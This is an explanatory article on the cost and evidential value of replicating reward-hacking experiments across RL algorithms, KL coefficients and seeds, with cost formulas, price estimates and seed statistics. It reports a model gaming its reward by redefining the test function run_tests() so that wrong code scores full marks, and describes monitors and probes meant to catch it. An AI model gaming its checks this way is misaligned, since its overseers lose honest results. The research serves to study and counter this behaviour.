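# The compute cost and evidential value of replicating AI safety results across training algorithms, KL coefficients and seeds

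## What it means to replicate a result across training algorithms

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to prompts, a program or a second model gives each response a number (the reward), and an update rule makes high-scoring responses more likely. Many AI safety experiments study what goes wrong in this process and how to prevent it, usually by training a small model with one update rule and a few random seeds. Multi-optimizer replication means repeating such an experiment with several update rules, and usually with several strengths of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Researchers do this to test whether the result holds outside the original configuration.

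### Reward hacking and experiments on it

Reward hacking means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides a clean example. It trained Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, on LeetCode programming problems, and each prompt told the model that the function `run_tests()` would evaluate its answer. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed the tests earned another 3.0. The flaw is that if the model defines `run_tests()` in its own code, that version replaces the real one. A wrong program with an empty `run_tests()` therefore earns 3.5, the same as a correct program.

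A countermeasure is a change to training meant to reduce reward hacking. Experiments on countermeasures compare arms, which are conditions that differ only in the thing under study. Wong and colleagues trained one arm with the loophole open and no countermeasure, one with the loophole removed, and others in which a monitor flagged hacks and a penalty lowered the reward for flagged responses. The arm without the loophole matters because a model can have a low hack rate (the share of responses that are hacks) simply by learning nothing in training. So they measured both the share of trained models that ended up hacking and how well the trained models solved problems once the loophole was gone.

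### The objective and the KL coefficient

Most of these experiments maximize the same quantity, which Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write in essence as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

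Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model (usually the starting model), y is a response and R its reward. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over responses the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. A response that has become a thousand times more likely has a log ratio of about 6.9, so its penalty is 0.007 points of reward at β = 0.001, 0.28 at β = 0.04 and 2.1 at β = 0.3. A hack of the test function earns 3 points, so only the penalty at β = 0.3 would do much to deter it.

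A larger KL coefficient (β) keeps the model closer to where it started. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty controls how far the model moves but not in which direction, so it holds back useful learning along with hacking. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a heavier KL penalty suppressed reward hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. β is a background setting in some experiments and a crude countermeasure to reward hacking in others.

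### Four training algorithms

A training algorithm turns rewards into updates to the model. The common ones differ mainly in how they compute the advantage, which is a response's reward minus a baseline estimate of the expected reward, and in how they limit the change from a single update.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trains a value function to predict future reward and computes the advantage from the difference between the outcome and the prediction. It limits updates by clipping. Once a token with positive advantage is more than 1 + ε times as likely as it was before the update (ε is often 0.2), raising its probability further does not increase the objective.

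Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no value function. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 responses to each question, subtracted the group's mean reward from each reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but adds the KL penalty directly to the loss, while PPO for language models usually puts it in the reward.

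REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's reward, and doesn't rescale the difference. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models, treating a whole response as a single action and including the KL penalty in the reward. They left out clipping because it took effect less than 5% of the time in their PPO runs.

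*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an algorithm that keeps GRPO's advantage calculation but raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28 while leaving the lower one at 0.2, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The algorithm also discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, and it drops the KL penalty.

These differences could change whether a countermeasure appears to work. Suppose 15 of 16 responses to a prompt are wrong programs worth 0.5 each, and the other is a hack worth 3.5. RLOO gives the hack an advantage of 3.0, and GRPO gives it about 3.9. A penalty that takes 1.5 points off the hack halves its advantage under RLOO but leaves it unchanged under GRPO, because the standard deviation shrinks in the same proportion as the hack's lead over the other responses. If some responses are honestly correct, the penalty does lower the hack's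 advantage under GRPO, since the hack then scores below them. On hard prompts, where every other response is wrong, the penalty has no effect under GRPO until it is large enough to eliminate the hack's whole lead.

The same KL coefficient β also constrains training differently in different algorithms. GRPO rescales the rewards but not the KL penalty, so β = 0.04 in GRPO is a different constraint from β = 0.04 in RLOO. DAPO has no β unless the experimenter adds the KL penalty back.

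### Two meanings of "optimizer"

In "multi-optimizer replication", "optimizer" means the training algorithm. Most machine-learning engineers use the word for the rule that applies gradients to weights, which is less ambiguously called the "gradient optimizer". Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient times a step size from the weights. Adam and its variant AdamW also keep running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and use them to scale the step for each weight separately. The training algorithm and the gradient optimizer can be chosen independently. For example, Schulman and colleagues note that one can optimize the PPO loss with SGD or, usually with better results, Adam.

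Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, varied both the RL algorithm and the optimizer. Under GRPO, SGD matched or beat AdamW on most of their mathematics and coding comparisons, and they report that the finding extends to PPO. However, they measured accuracy, and the choice of optimizer could matter more for hacking. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), an effect on hacking first seen with Adam and exact gradients also appeared under plain SGD and, separately, under GRPO with sampled responses. The choices of algorithm and optimizer can also interact. Adam divides out much of the gradient's overall size, so it can cancel part of the difference between RLOO and GRPO in the example above, while SGD would leave it in.

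### Runs, seeds and grids

A run is one complete training of one model. A seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness, though studies differ in what it controls. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, it sets the order of the training data and the software's random number generators. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) retests a finding that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Its seed sets the initial adapter weights and the data order, but all five seeds use the same teacher data, so the spread between seeds doesn't include the variation that new teacher data would add.

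A setting is one combination of training algorithm, KL coefficient and other hyperparameters. A full grid runs every arm in every setting with several seeds, so two arms, four algorithms, three coefficients and five seeds make 120 runs. The subliminal-learning replication used this kind of grid over other factors: three base models, two tasks, three categories of trait and five seeds. With one extra ablation, it took about 1,094 rounds of data generation, fine-tuning and evaluation, which was feasible because each round took about half a GPU-hour.

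Statistical confidence depends on the number of runs. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity to which an experimenter can independently assign a treatment. A training countermeasure can be assigned only to a whole run, not to individual responses from the finished model, so ten thousand responses from one model still count as one run. Treating them as independent samples is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives an example from networking, in which a student simulates a million packets in a single run and reports a sample size of a million. Krishnamachari's default remedy is to reduce each run to one number and compute statistics across those numbers. Saving checkpoints during a run doesn't increase the sample size either, and *General progress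 substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of the same run.

The arithmetic is unforgiving. With n runs and m responses from each, the squared standard error of the average hack rate is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{response}}^2}{n\,m}$$

and more responses shrink only the second term. Suppose hack rates average 50% and vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 points. One run with 10,000 responses then has a standard error of 20 points. Five runs with 200 responses each, a tenth as many in all, bring it down to about 9.

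Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, ask how one would test whether outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice. Comparing one strain of each isn't enough, however many mice are tested, because any two strains may differ for reasons unrelated to inbreeding. By the same reasoning, ten GRPO seeds provide ten units of evidence about GRPO but only one about training algorithms in general. The analogy is imperfect, since nobody draws algorithms at random from a population. DAPO is a modified GRPO, so agreement between those two should count for less than agreement between methods with little in common.

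### Four kinds of claim

How much replication a paper needs depends on what it claims.

One training run is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. For example, if Qwen3-4B learns to overwrite its tests in a single run, then such a model can learn to do this. Further runs provide evidence about how often it happens.

Showing that a countermeasure works in a stated setup requires several seeds in each arm, all run in the same setting. Wong and colleagues ran ten seeds. A second algorithm is unnecessary if the claim is limited to that setup.

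To claim that a countermeasure works across setups, researchers have to check for interactions, meaning differences in its effect between settings. This requires runs with and without the countermeasure in every setting. If models hack more under RLOO than under GRPO, but the countermeasure lowers the hack rate by the same number of percentage points under both, the choice of algorithm affects how much models hack but has little bearing on the claim.

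Experiments on small models cannot establish that a countermeasure will work in a frontier developer's training, however many algorithms, KL coefficients and seeds they cover. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO resisted an exploitable reward far better than DAPO in models with two billion parameters, but the two did about equally well at eight billion. Because the ranking changed over a fourfold increase in size, it is a poor guide to much larger models. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. They studied a single small model with known loopholes, and write that testing in production environments would have to come next.

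### The dispute

People who want replication across algorithms worry that a result from one setup is an artefact of that setup. If the choice of algorithm changes how much a model hacks, then a countermeasure tested only under GRPO may have worked because of GRPO. Krishnamachari calls a result from a single operating point "an anecdote" rather than an evaluation. Naming the algorithm also doesn't fully specify the setup. When the DAPO team first ran GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model, the model scored 30 on a mathematics competition benchmark where DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same base model, and the team suspected that the published recipe had left out critical details.

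One objection is that the extra runs would crowd out new research. Some groups don't have enough compute for a second seed, let alone a second algorithm. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports only one run per condition because compute was limited. It therefore forgoes formal inference and calls for at least five seeds in any follow-up. Better-funded projects also have to choose between replication and new research. Wong and colleagues tuned their hyperparameters once, on the coding task, and froze them to keep the comparisons clean. They used their runs for ten seeds, three environments and many monitor designs, and still left some runs unextended for budget reasons. Repeating everything under three more algorithms would have quadrupled the number of runs or, with the same number of runs, cut the number of designs they could compare to about a quarter.

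That estimate leaves out tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SGD needs a much larger learning rate than AdamW, and a new training algorithm can also need its own adjustments. A model that barely learns in the RLOO arm will also barely hack, and a careless researcher could mistake that for evidence that the countermeasure works.

Few people on either side would defend a broad claim based on one setting. They disagree about whether researchers should by default run the replications a broad claim needs, or make the narrow claim and move on. The answer depends on how much a run costs, and on how much a countermeasure's effect varies between settings compared with how much it varies between seeds.

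## What a full grid of runs costs

The basic cost of a full grid is the number of runs times the GPU-hours each run takes (a GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour) times the price of a GPU-hour. A realistic budget also has to cover tuning, crashed runs, evaluation, fees for models that act as judges, and staff time:

$$C \;=\; \frac{p}{1-f}\sum_{g=1}^{G} h_g\,(AKS + T)\;+\;AGKS\,(e+j)\;+\;W$$

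A, G, K and S are the numbers of arms, algorithms, KL coefficients and seeds. T is the number of tuning runs for each algorithm, h_g is the number of GPU-hours a run takes under algorithm g, p is the price of a GPU-hour, and f is the share of GPU time lost to crashes. Each finished run also costs e to evaluate and an average of j in judge fees. W is the cost of engineering time.

The hours differ between algorithms because some do more work per update. PPO also trains a value function. DAPO samples new prompts to replace the ones it discards, so if it discards half of them, it generates about twice as many responses per update. The examples below use one figure for all algorithms, so their estimates are somewhat low for PPO and DAPO.

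### GPU-hours and rental prices

Wong and colleagues report 8–12 GPU-hours per run for their Qwen3-4B experiments, on Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. They reduced the compute by training a small adapter instead of all four billion weights, switching off the model's reasoning and capping coding answers at 1,536 tokens. In an earlier version of the experiment, 200 training steps took about three hours on four H200s, or 12 GPU-hours. The later coding runs fit 400 steps into 8–12 GPU-hours, so each step took at most half as many GPU-hours as before. Some of the earlier runs needed a fifth GPU for a probe (a classifier that reads the model's internal activations). Those runs took about 3.5 hours and cost about $60 each, or about $3.43 per GPU-hour.

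EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H200's rental price at $6.88 on November 28, twice the earlier figure and 14.7% more than a week before. The H100, which has the same processor but less and slower memory, rented for $2.95. A four-billion-parameter model with an adapter should fit on an H100, so a group could cut its bill by about half by switching, even if each run took a little longer.

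The price of a single chip also depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which covers more than 35 providers, listed H200s from $1.00 in September, though the lowest listings may be spot capacity that a provider can take back mid-run. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply at about the time the H200 index jumped. Any dollar figure for a grid could therefore be wrong by a factor of two within months. The calculations below use a low price of $3.43 and a high price of $6.88.

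Managed fine-tuning services often charge by the token instead. A 400-step run with 256 responses per step generates 102,400 responses, or up to 157 million tokens. A grid of 90 such runs generates up to 14 billion tokens. These services are useful for a grid only if customers can choose the training algorithm and set β.

### A grid of 90 runs

Suppose a group tests a penalty on detected hacks by training models with and without it, under three algorithms, three KL coefficients and five seeds. That makes 90 runs. At 12 GPU-hours each, they take 1,080 GPU-hours and cost about $3,700 at the low price or $7,400 at the high one. One machine with four H200s would finish them in about 11 days.

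The same comparison in one setting takes 10 runs and costs between $410 and $830. The grid costs nine times as much, about $3,700 to $7,500, which is still a modest sum.

A countermeasure is the most expensive thing to add to the grid. Each one needs its own arm, which adds 45 runs and $1,850 at the low price. At the same price, one more KL coefficient adds 30 runs and about $1,230, and one more algorithm adds the same 30 runs plus its tuning. One more seed in every setting adds 18 runs and $740.

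That matters because studies of countermeasures often have many arms. Wong and colleagues compared probes with judges, and penalties with dropping flagged responses. They also tested several penalty weights and detection thresholds, and simulated monitors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. With eight arms, the example grows to 360 runs and 4,320 GPU-hours, which costs $14,800 to $29,700 and takes 45 days on the four-GPU machine.

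### Tuning each algorithm

These totals hold only if the group already knows good hyperparameters for all three algorithms. Usually it knows them for only one. If it uses that algorithm's learning rate and clipping limits for the others, it compares one tuned algorithm with two untuned ones.

A group that runs each algorithm once with default values may see a large difference between them and miss that much of it comes from the setup. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied how performance grows with compute and assembled a training recipe called ScaleRL. In an early comparison, performance with DAPO's loss function levelled off well below performance with CISPO, an alternative that caps how much weight a token gets instead of cutting off its contribution to the update. When they put DAPO's loss into the finished recipe,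 which had improved the other details, performance levelled off at about the same level as with CISPO. They conclude that a carefully tuned DAPO can do as well in the long run, although CISPO is much less sensitive to its clipping setting.

Numerical precision had a similar effect. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, the estimated ceiling on its pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61 in the early setup. The change made little difference to an eight-billion-parameter model in the finished recipe, but they report large gains for GRPO- and DAPO-style losses. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning implementation details as well as the learning rate.

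Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends trying ten learning rates over a wide range for each new base model, then searching again within the best part of the range. A new training algorithm should get at least the first of these searches. Ten tuning runs for each of three algorithms add 30 runs to the example, for a total of 120 runs and 1,440 GPU-hours, which cost between $4,900 and $9,900. With eight arms, the total is 390 runs, at a cost of $16,100 to $32,200. Tuning accounts for a quarter of the runs in the small grid but only 8% in the large one, because all the arms share the same tuning runs.

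Sharing hyperparameters is a compromise, because the best learning rate could depend on β and on the countermeasure. But tuning every combination of arm, algorithm and coefficient separately would take 180 runs, twice as many as the grid itself. It takes fewer runs to tune each algorithm once, with the loophole removed, and choose the hyperparameters with which the model learns the task best. Hack rates should play no part in the choice, because a researcher could otherwise search each algorithm for a learning rate that happens to make the countermeasure look good. Wong and colleagues also tuned for performance.

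Some benchmarks in other fields require tuning. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, describes The Well, a collection of physics simulations for testing machine-learning models. Its protocol trains each model on 16 datasets with five learning rates, for 12 hours each, so testing one new architecture takes 960 GPU-hours on H100s. Four fifths of that compute goes to learning rates that turn out not to be the best, but no architecture scores poorly because someone guessed its learning rate badly.

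Shorter tuning runs would save money but could lead researchers to pick the wrong learning rate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted curves to the early part of training and used them to predict performance at up to twice the compute. The predictions were very reliable for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning, where training was noisier. Halving the length of the 30 tuning runs saves about $620 at the low price, which is too little to justify the risk on a coding task. When a run takes thousands of GPU-hours, researchers have little choice but to shorten the tuning runs.

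### The cost of finding a recipe

Ten runs can be enough to adjust a recipe that already works, but finding one takes many more. Lambert estimates in his book that developing a post-training recipe can easily use 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few training runs. For Tülu 3, an open family of language models, the team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on seven-billion-parameter models before producing its final model.

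Those figures come from models meant for general use, and an experiment with one model and one loophole should need less. But researchers still have to find a loophole the model will discover, a reward it can learn from and a sufficient number of training steps. If the 10 to 100 ratio held, a single-setting study with 10 final runs would need another 100 to 1,000 runs in development, which would cost $4,100 to $41,000 at the low price.

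Going from one setting to nine adds 80 runs, and tuning the two new algorithms adds another 20. Those 100 runs nearly double the compute of a project that used 100 runs in development, but add only a tenth to one that used 1,000. The ninefold increase applies to the last stage of the work, and most of the compute may be used before then.

The same ratio implies a larger compute budget if a new algorithm needs its own recipe. Suppose the model never finds the loophole under RLOO, or PPO's value function fails to learn from such a sparse reward. The group then has to go back to development, and each additional algorithm could take as much compute as the original project. Ten tuning runs per algorithm is a reasonable allowance only if the new algorithms work almost immediately.

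### Judges

In some experiments, judge models cost more than GPUs. Wong and colleagues' judge-based monitors scored responses during training, which takes about 100,000 calls in a 400-step run. The Hugging Face article gives input prices for two older models: $0.10 per million tokens for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and $15 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. If each call reads 2,000 tokens and returns a single number, judging one run costs about $20 with Gemini and $3,100 with Claude. If one of the two arms in the 90-run grid uses a judge, the total for those 45 runs is $920 with Gemini or $138,000 with Claude. The Gemini total is a quarter of the low estimate for running the whole grid, and the Claude total is 37 times that estimate.

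A group can't always solve this by using the cheapest judge, because a weak judge could make the countermeasure look less effective than it is. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, more capable judges tended to be harder for a model to learn to fool.

Some environments also need judges to calculate the reward, so every arm has to use them. In one of Wong and colleagues' other environments, the model writes short biographies. Scoring each one takes one call to extract its factual claims, another to check them against Wikipedia and a third to rate the writing. To limit costs, the researchers shortened the Wikipedia text to about 2,000 tokens. They also trained for 200 steps instead of 400, partly because of limited resources and partly because hacking appeared sooner there. GPUs may also sit idle while they wait for the judges' scores. Waiting for an outside service to answer accounts for most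 of the variation between 8 and 12 GPU-hours per run.

### Evaluation

Measuring a finished model's hack rate takes far less compute than training it. Ten answers to each of the coding environment's 238 test problems make 2,380 responses, about 2% of the number the model wrote during training. If a judge is needed, its fees can also be small. *R2-Write* (2026), which trained a model to reflect on and revise its own writing, spent $1.90 and $2.70 on judge fees for two writing benchmarks. If those are the prices for one model, testing all 90 models on both would cost about $410.

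Costs rise quickly when researchers also test whether a model that hacks its tests misbehaves in longer tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models on tasks that take many steps and use tools, cost about $40,000 to run for nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages $490 per model per benchmark, so running one agent benchmark on the 90-run grid would cost $44,000 at the same rate. A model with four billion parameters is far cheaper to run than the leaderboard's commercial models, so the grid should cost less than this, but testing could still cost more than training. The Hugging Face article estimates that running each test eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost to about $320,000.

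Evaluating every saved checkpoint also adds to the cost. The Hugging Face article gives the example of Pythia, a set of 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, and notes that testing every checkpoint may cost more than training the models did. For a grid, it is usually enough to track the hack rate on the responses the model writes during training, which take no extra compute to generate, and to run the expensive tests only on the final model.

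Researchers can also shorten many evaluations. On benchmarks with fixed questions, they have cut compute by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. On agent benchmarks, they have cut it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. No general method exists for benchmarks that train models as part of the test, because the trained model is what they evaluate. A replication grid has the same limit, since a group can ask each model fewer questions but still has to train all 90 models.

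### Crashes and staff time

Some GPU time goes to runs that never finish. Lambert's book quotes the developers of Olmo 3, an open 32-billion-parameter model, who lost at least one day to stability problems in a final RL stage of about five days. At that rate, f in the formula is 0.2, and the 1,440 GPU-hours for the grid and its tuning become 1,800. A short run on four GPUs probably fails less often than a long one on hundreds, so 0.2 is a cautious allowance.

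Researchers should rerun a training job only if the hardware or software failed. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, 40% of runs under one strong penalty ended with a model that gave almost nothing but wrong answers, and they counted those runs as failures of the countermeasure. A group that treated them as crashes and reran them with new seeds would have discarded the evidence that the countermeasure can fail.

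Staff time is harder to price. Someone has to implement each new algorithm or adapt an existing version, connect it to the environment and the monitor, and check that it learns. If that takes a week per algorithm and a researcher's week costs $3,000, two new algorithms cost $6,000, which is more than the 90 runs cost at the low GPU price. With tuning, a 20% loss to crashes and a cheap judge in one arm, the whole example costs about $13,000 at the low GPU price and $19,000 at the high one. The 90 successful runs account for less than 40% of either total.

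### Longer runs

The same 90-run design becomes unaffordable as runs get longer. The table prices every GPU-hour at $3.43 and leaves out tuning and other overheads.

| Type of run | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 90 runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B coding experiment (Wong and colleagues) | 12 | 1,080 | $3,700 |
| RL training of a writing model (*R2-Write*) | 580 | 52,200 | $179,000 |
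| Early comparisons of design choices (Khatri and colleagues) | 4,000 | 360,000 | $1.2 million |
| Tests of the ScaleRL recipe (Khatri and colleagues) | 16,000 | 1.44 million | $4.9 million |
| Largest ScaleRL run (Khatri and colleagues) | 100,000 | 9 million | $31 million |

Using a single price for every row ignores differences between chips. *R2-Write* used A100s, which are older and usually cheaper, so the cost in its row is probably too high. Khatri and colleagues used GB200s, which are newer and faster than H200s. At the lowest GB200 price on GPUTable in September, $6.22, the last row would come to $56 million.

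The length of training and of the model's responses matters at least as much as model size here. The ScaleRL model in the last row has eight billion parameters, twice as many as Qwen3-4B, but a run takes more than 8,000 times as many GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues trained for 7,400 steps instead of 400, used much larger batches and let the model write long chains of reasoning. Even their standard runs allowed 12,288 tokens of reasoning, eight times the limit for an entire answer in the Qwen3-4B coding experiment.

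A run of 100,000 GPU-hours is no longer unusual for training a reasoning model. Khatri and colleagues cite that figure for the RL training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. The Olmo team produced Olmo 3.1 by continuing its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Ninety 21-day runs, one after another on the same cluster, would take more than five years.

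To work at this scale, Khatri and colleagues gave up testing every combination of design choices and repeating most runs. Their entire study used a little over 400,000 GPU-hours, less than a twentieth of what the 90-run grid would need at the largest size. They compared design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, then tested the finished recipe by undoing one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. They report seven of these variants. They did the longest run once. To estimate how much results vary by chance, they trained the finished recipe three times and applied the resulting error margin to the other comparisons. Testing all combinations of seven two-way choices would have taken 128 runs and two million GPU-hours, five times what the whole study used, with only one seed per combination.

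Khatri and colleagues' baseline, which resembles GRPO with DAPO's clipping, became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a version with CISPO did so after about 7,000. Some runs in a large grid therefore couldn't be completed, whatever the budget, until someone made the algorithm stable enough.

A full grid is cheap for runs of about 10 GPU-hours, expensive at a few hundred and unaffordable for nearly everyone at several thousand. At the low price and without overheads, $10,000 pays for 90 runs of up to 32 GPU-hours each, and $100,000 pays for 90 runs of up to 324. The Qwen3-4B experiment woulduse just over a third of the $10,000 budget. Even $100,000 is too little for a full grid of *R2-Write*'s runs, which are ordinary for current language model research.

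## How much results change with the random seed

Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce one model that hacks half the time and another that never hacks. With too few seeds, a researcher therefore can't tell whether a countermeasure had any effect. Adding seeds is the easiest way to extend a grid, because it needs no new code or tuning, but it can't show whether a result depends on the algorithm.

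### Two versions of one experiment

Wong and colleagues published their coding experiment in December 2025 with three seeds per condition, and a much larger version in November 2026 with ten. In the first version, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. With the loophole open and no countermeasure, it found the hack after about 80 to 100 steps and ended up hacking on about 79% of test problems.

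In most runs with a monitor, hacking either stayed near zero or rose to 40–60%, so an average over three runs can mislead. In one condition, the researchers penalized answers flagged by a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. The average hack rate was 15%, but the model learned to hack in only one of the three runs, so the individual rates were probably close to 0%, 0% and 45%. In another condition, they dropped any answer that a judge model flagged, and the model learned to hack in two of the three runs. Results varied just as much with inoculation prompting, which presents the hack as acceptable during training. Some of the resulting models rarely hacked at test time, while others almost always did.

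A penalty based on a probe did much better. None of the three runs produced more than 3 hacks among its 51,200 training responses.

An intermediate version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added a medical environment that gives the model partial reward for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Its abstract lists variability across training runs among the remaining challenges.

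The November 2026 study added the biography environment and ran every condition ten times. Without a countermeasure, the model hacked in every run on the standard coding problems. With a probe penalty, it still hacked in most runs, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained one. The first study had reported no hacking under a probe penalty, so the result seems to have reversed, but the number of seeds was only one of several changes between the studies.

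| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds per condition | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 (200 for biographies) |
| Probe | Logistic regression on layer 34 | Small neural network with attention on layer 22 |
| Data used to train the probe | Hacks of coding tests | Unrelated examples of deception and sycophancy |
| Chance that the probe ranks a random hack above a random honest answer | 99% | 84% |
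| Test problems | 113 | 238 |
| Main measure of failure | Average hack rate on test problems | Share of runs that hacked or degenerated |
| Result of the probe penalty | 0% hacking | Most runs hacked |

The probe is the most likely reason for the reversal. The first probe was trained on the same kind of hack it was supposed to catch. The later one was not, and at its chosen threshold it caught only about half of the coding hacks. Wong and colleagues also trained a newer probe on hacks from three of their own coding runs. It suppressed hacking when they reran those three seeds and when they ran seven new ones, which agrees with the 2025 result. However, they tested it on an easier set of problems, and easier problems reduce hacking even without a monitor.

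Longer training probably matters less. Under the later probe penalty, hacking seems to have become dominant within the first 200 steps, so a run stopped where the first study stopped would still have shown it.

Luck could have contributed too. If 70% of runs hack under a given penalty, none of three runs with different seeds will hack 2.7% of the time. If 55% do, the chance is 9%. The first study's significance tests did not address this possibility. They averaged each problem's scores over the three seeds and ten answers per seed, then compared conditions problem by problem. Such a test can show that a difference would hold on new problems, but it provides little evidence that the difference would hold in new runs.

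### Statistics for all-or-nothing outcomes

When outcomes are all or nothing, each run contributes little more than a yes or a no. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two arms of such runs. It takes the total number of hacked runs as fixed and asks how often chance alone would divide them between the arms at least as unevenly. Suppose all three runs without a countermeasure hack and none of the three with it do. There are 20 ways to choose which three of six runs hack, and two of them put all the hacking in one arm, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. For n seeds per arm, a perfect split gives

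$$p = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

An experiment with three seeds per arm cannot produce a significant result at the 5% level under Fisher's test, however well the countermeasure works. With four seeds per arm, the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.029.

Fisher's test is arguably too strict with so few runs. Barnard's test, which doesn't fix the total number of hacked runs, gives a p-value of 0.031 for the same 3–0 split. That is stronger evidence that the countermeasure has some effect, but a developer also wants to know how often it fails, and three runs provide very little evidence about that.

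If a countermeasure fails in a share q of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of three runs hack, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true hacking rate is 63%. If none of ten do, it is 26%. The first study saw no hacking in its three runs with the probe penalty, so the penalty could still fail more than half the time.

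The table applies both calculations to a countermeasure tested in an environment where the model hacks in every run without the countermeasure, as in the standard coding environment. The last column gives the chance of a significant result if the countermeasure prevents hacking in half of runs.

| Seeds per arm | p-value of a perfect split | Most hacked runs the countermeasure arm can have with p below 0.05 | Upper bound on the failure rate after zero hacked runs | Chance of detecting a drop from 100% to 50% |
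|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | No result is significant | 63% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0 | 53% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 1 | 45% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 5 | 26% | 62% |
| 20 | Far below 0.00001 | 15 | 14% | 99% |

Reaching the conventional 80% chance of detection takes 12 seeds per arm. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a drop from 60% of runs hacking to 40%, would take roughly 100 seeds per arm, or about $8,000 of GPU time for the two arms at the low price for Qwen3-4B runs.

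An experiment also needs fewer seeds if unprotected runs nearly always hack. If only 60% of them do, the experiment needs ten seeds per arm for an 80% chance of a significant result, even when the countermeasure works perfectly. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, 60% of unprotected runs hacked on the easier coding problems, compared with 100% on the standard ones. With ten runs in each group, Fisher's test gives p = 0.09 for that difference.

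Recording when a run starts hacking can be more informative than recording only whether it hacks. Wong and colleagues found that hacking began an average of 70 steps later on the easy problems (p < 0.001), although that comparison may include monitored runs. A delay is a weaker benefit than prevention, and a run that never hacks has no starting time to compare. To check whether the easy problems had only postponed the hacking, they continued those runs to 800 steps and saw little change.

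The definition of success can also decide whether a result is statistically significant. Suppose that of ten runs without a penalty, seven end up hacking, two collapse and one stays honest, while of ten runs with the penalty, two hack, one collapses and seven stay honest. Comparing how many runs hack gives p = 0.07, and comparing how many stay honest gives p = 0.02. The two comparisons differ only in how they treat the collapsed runs. Wong and colleagues count a collapse as a failure, but researchers should choose their rule, whatever it is, before they see the results.

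Averages also need careful reading, because a low share of cheating among passing solutions doesn't show whether the model still solves problems. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on coding problems and report that strong penalties cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. They also checked that the model still produced honest, correct solutions.

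### When seeds agree

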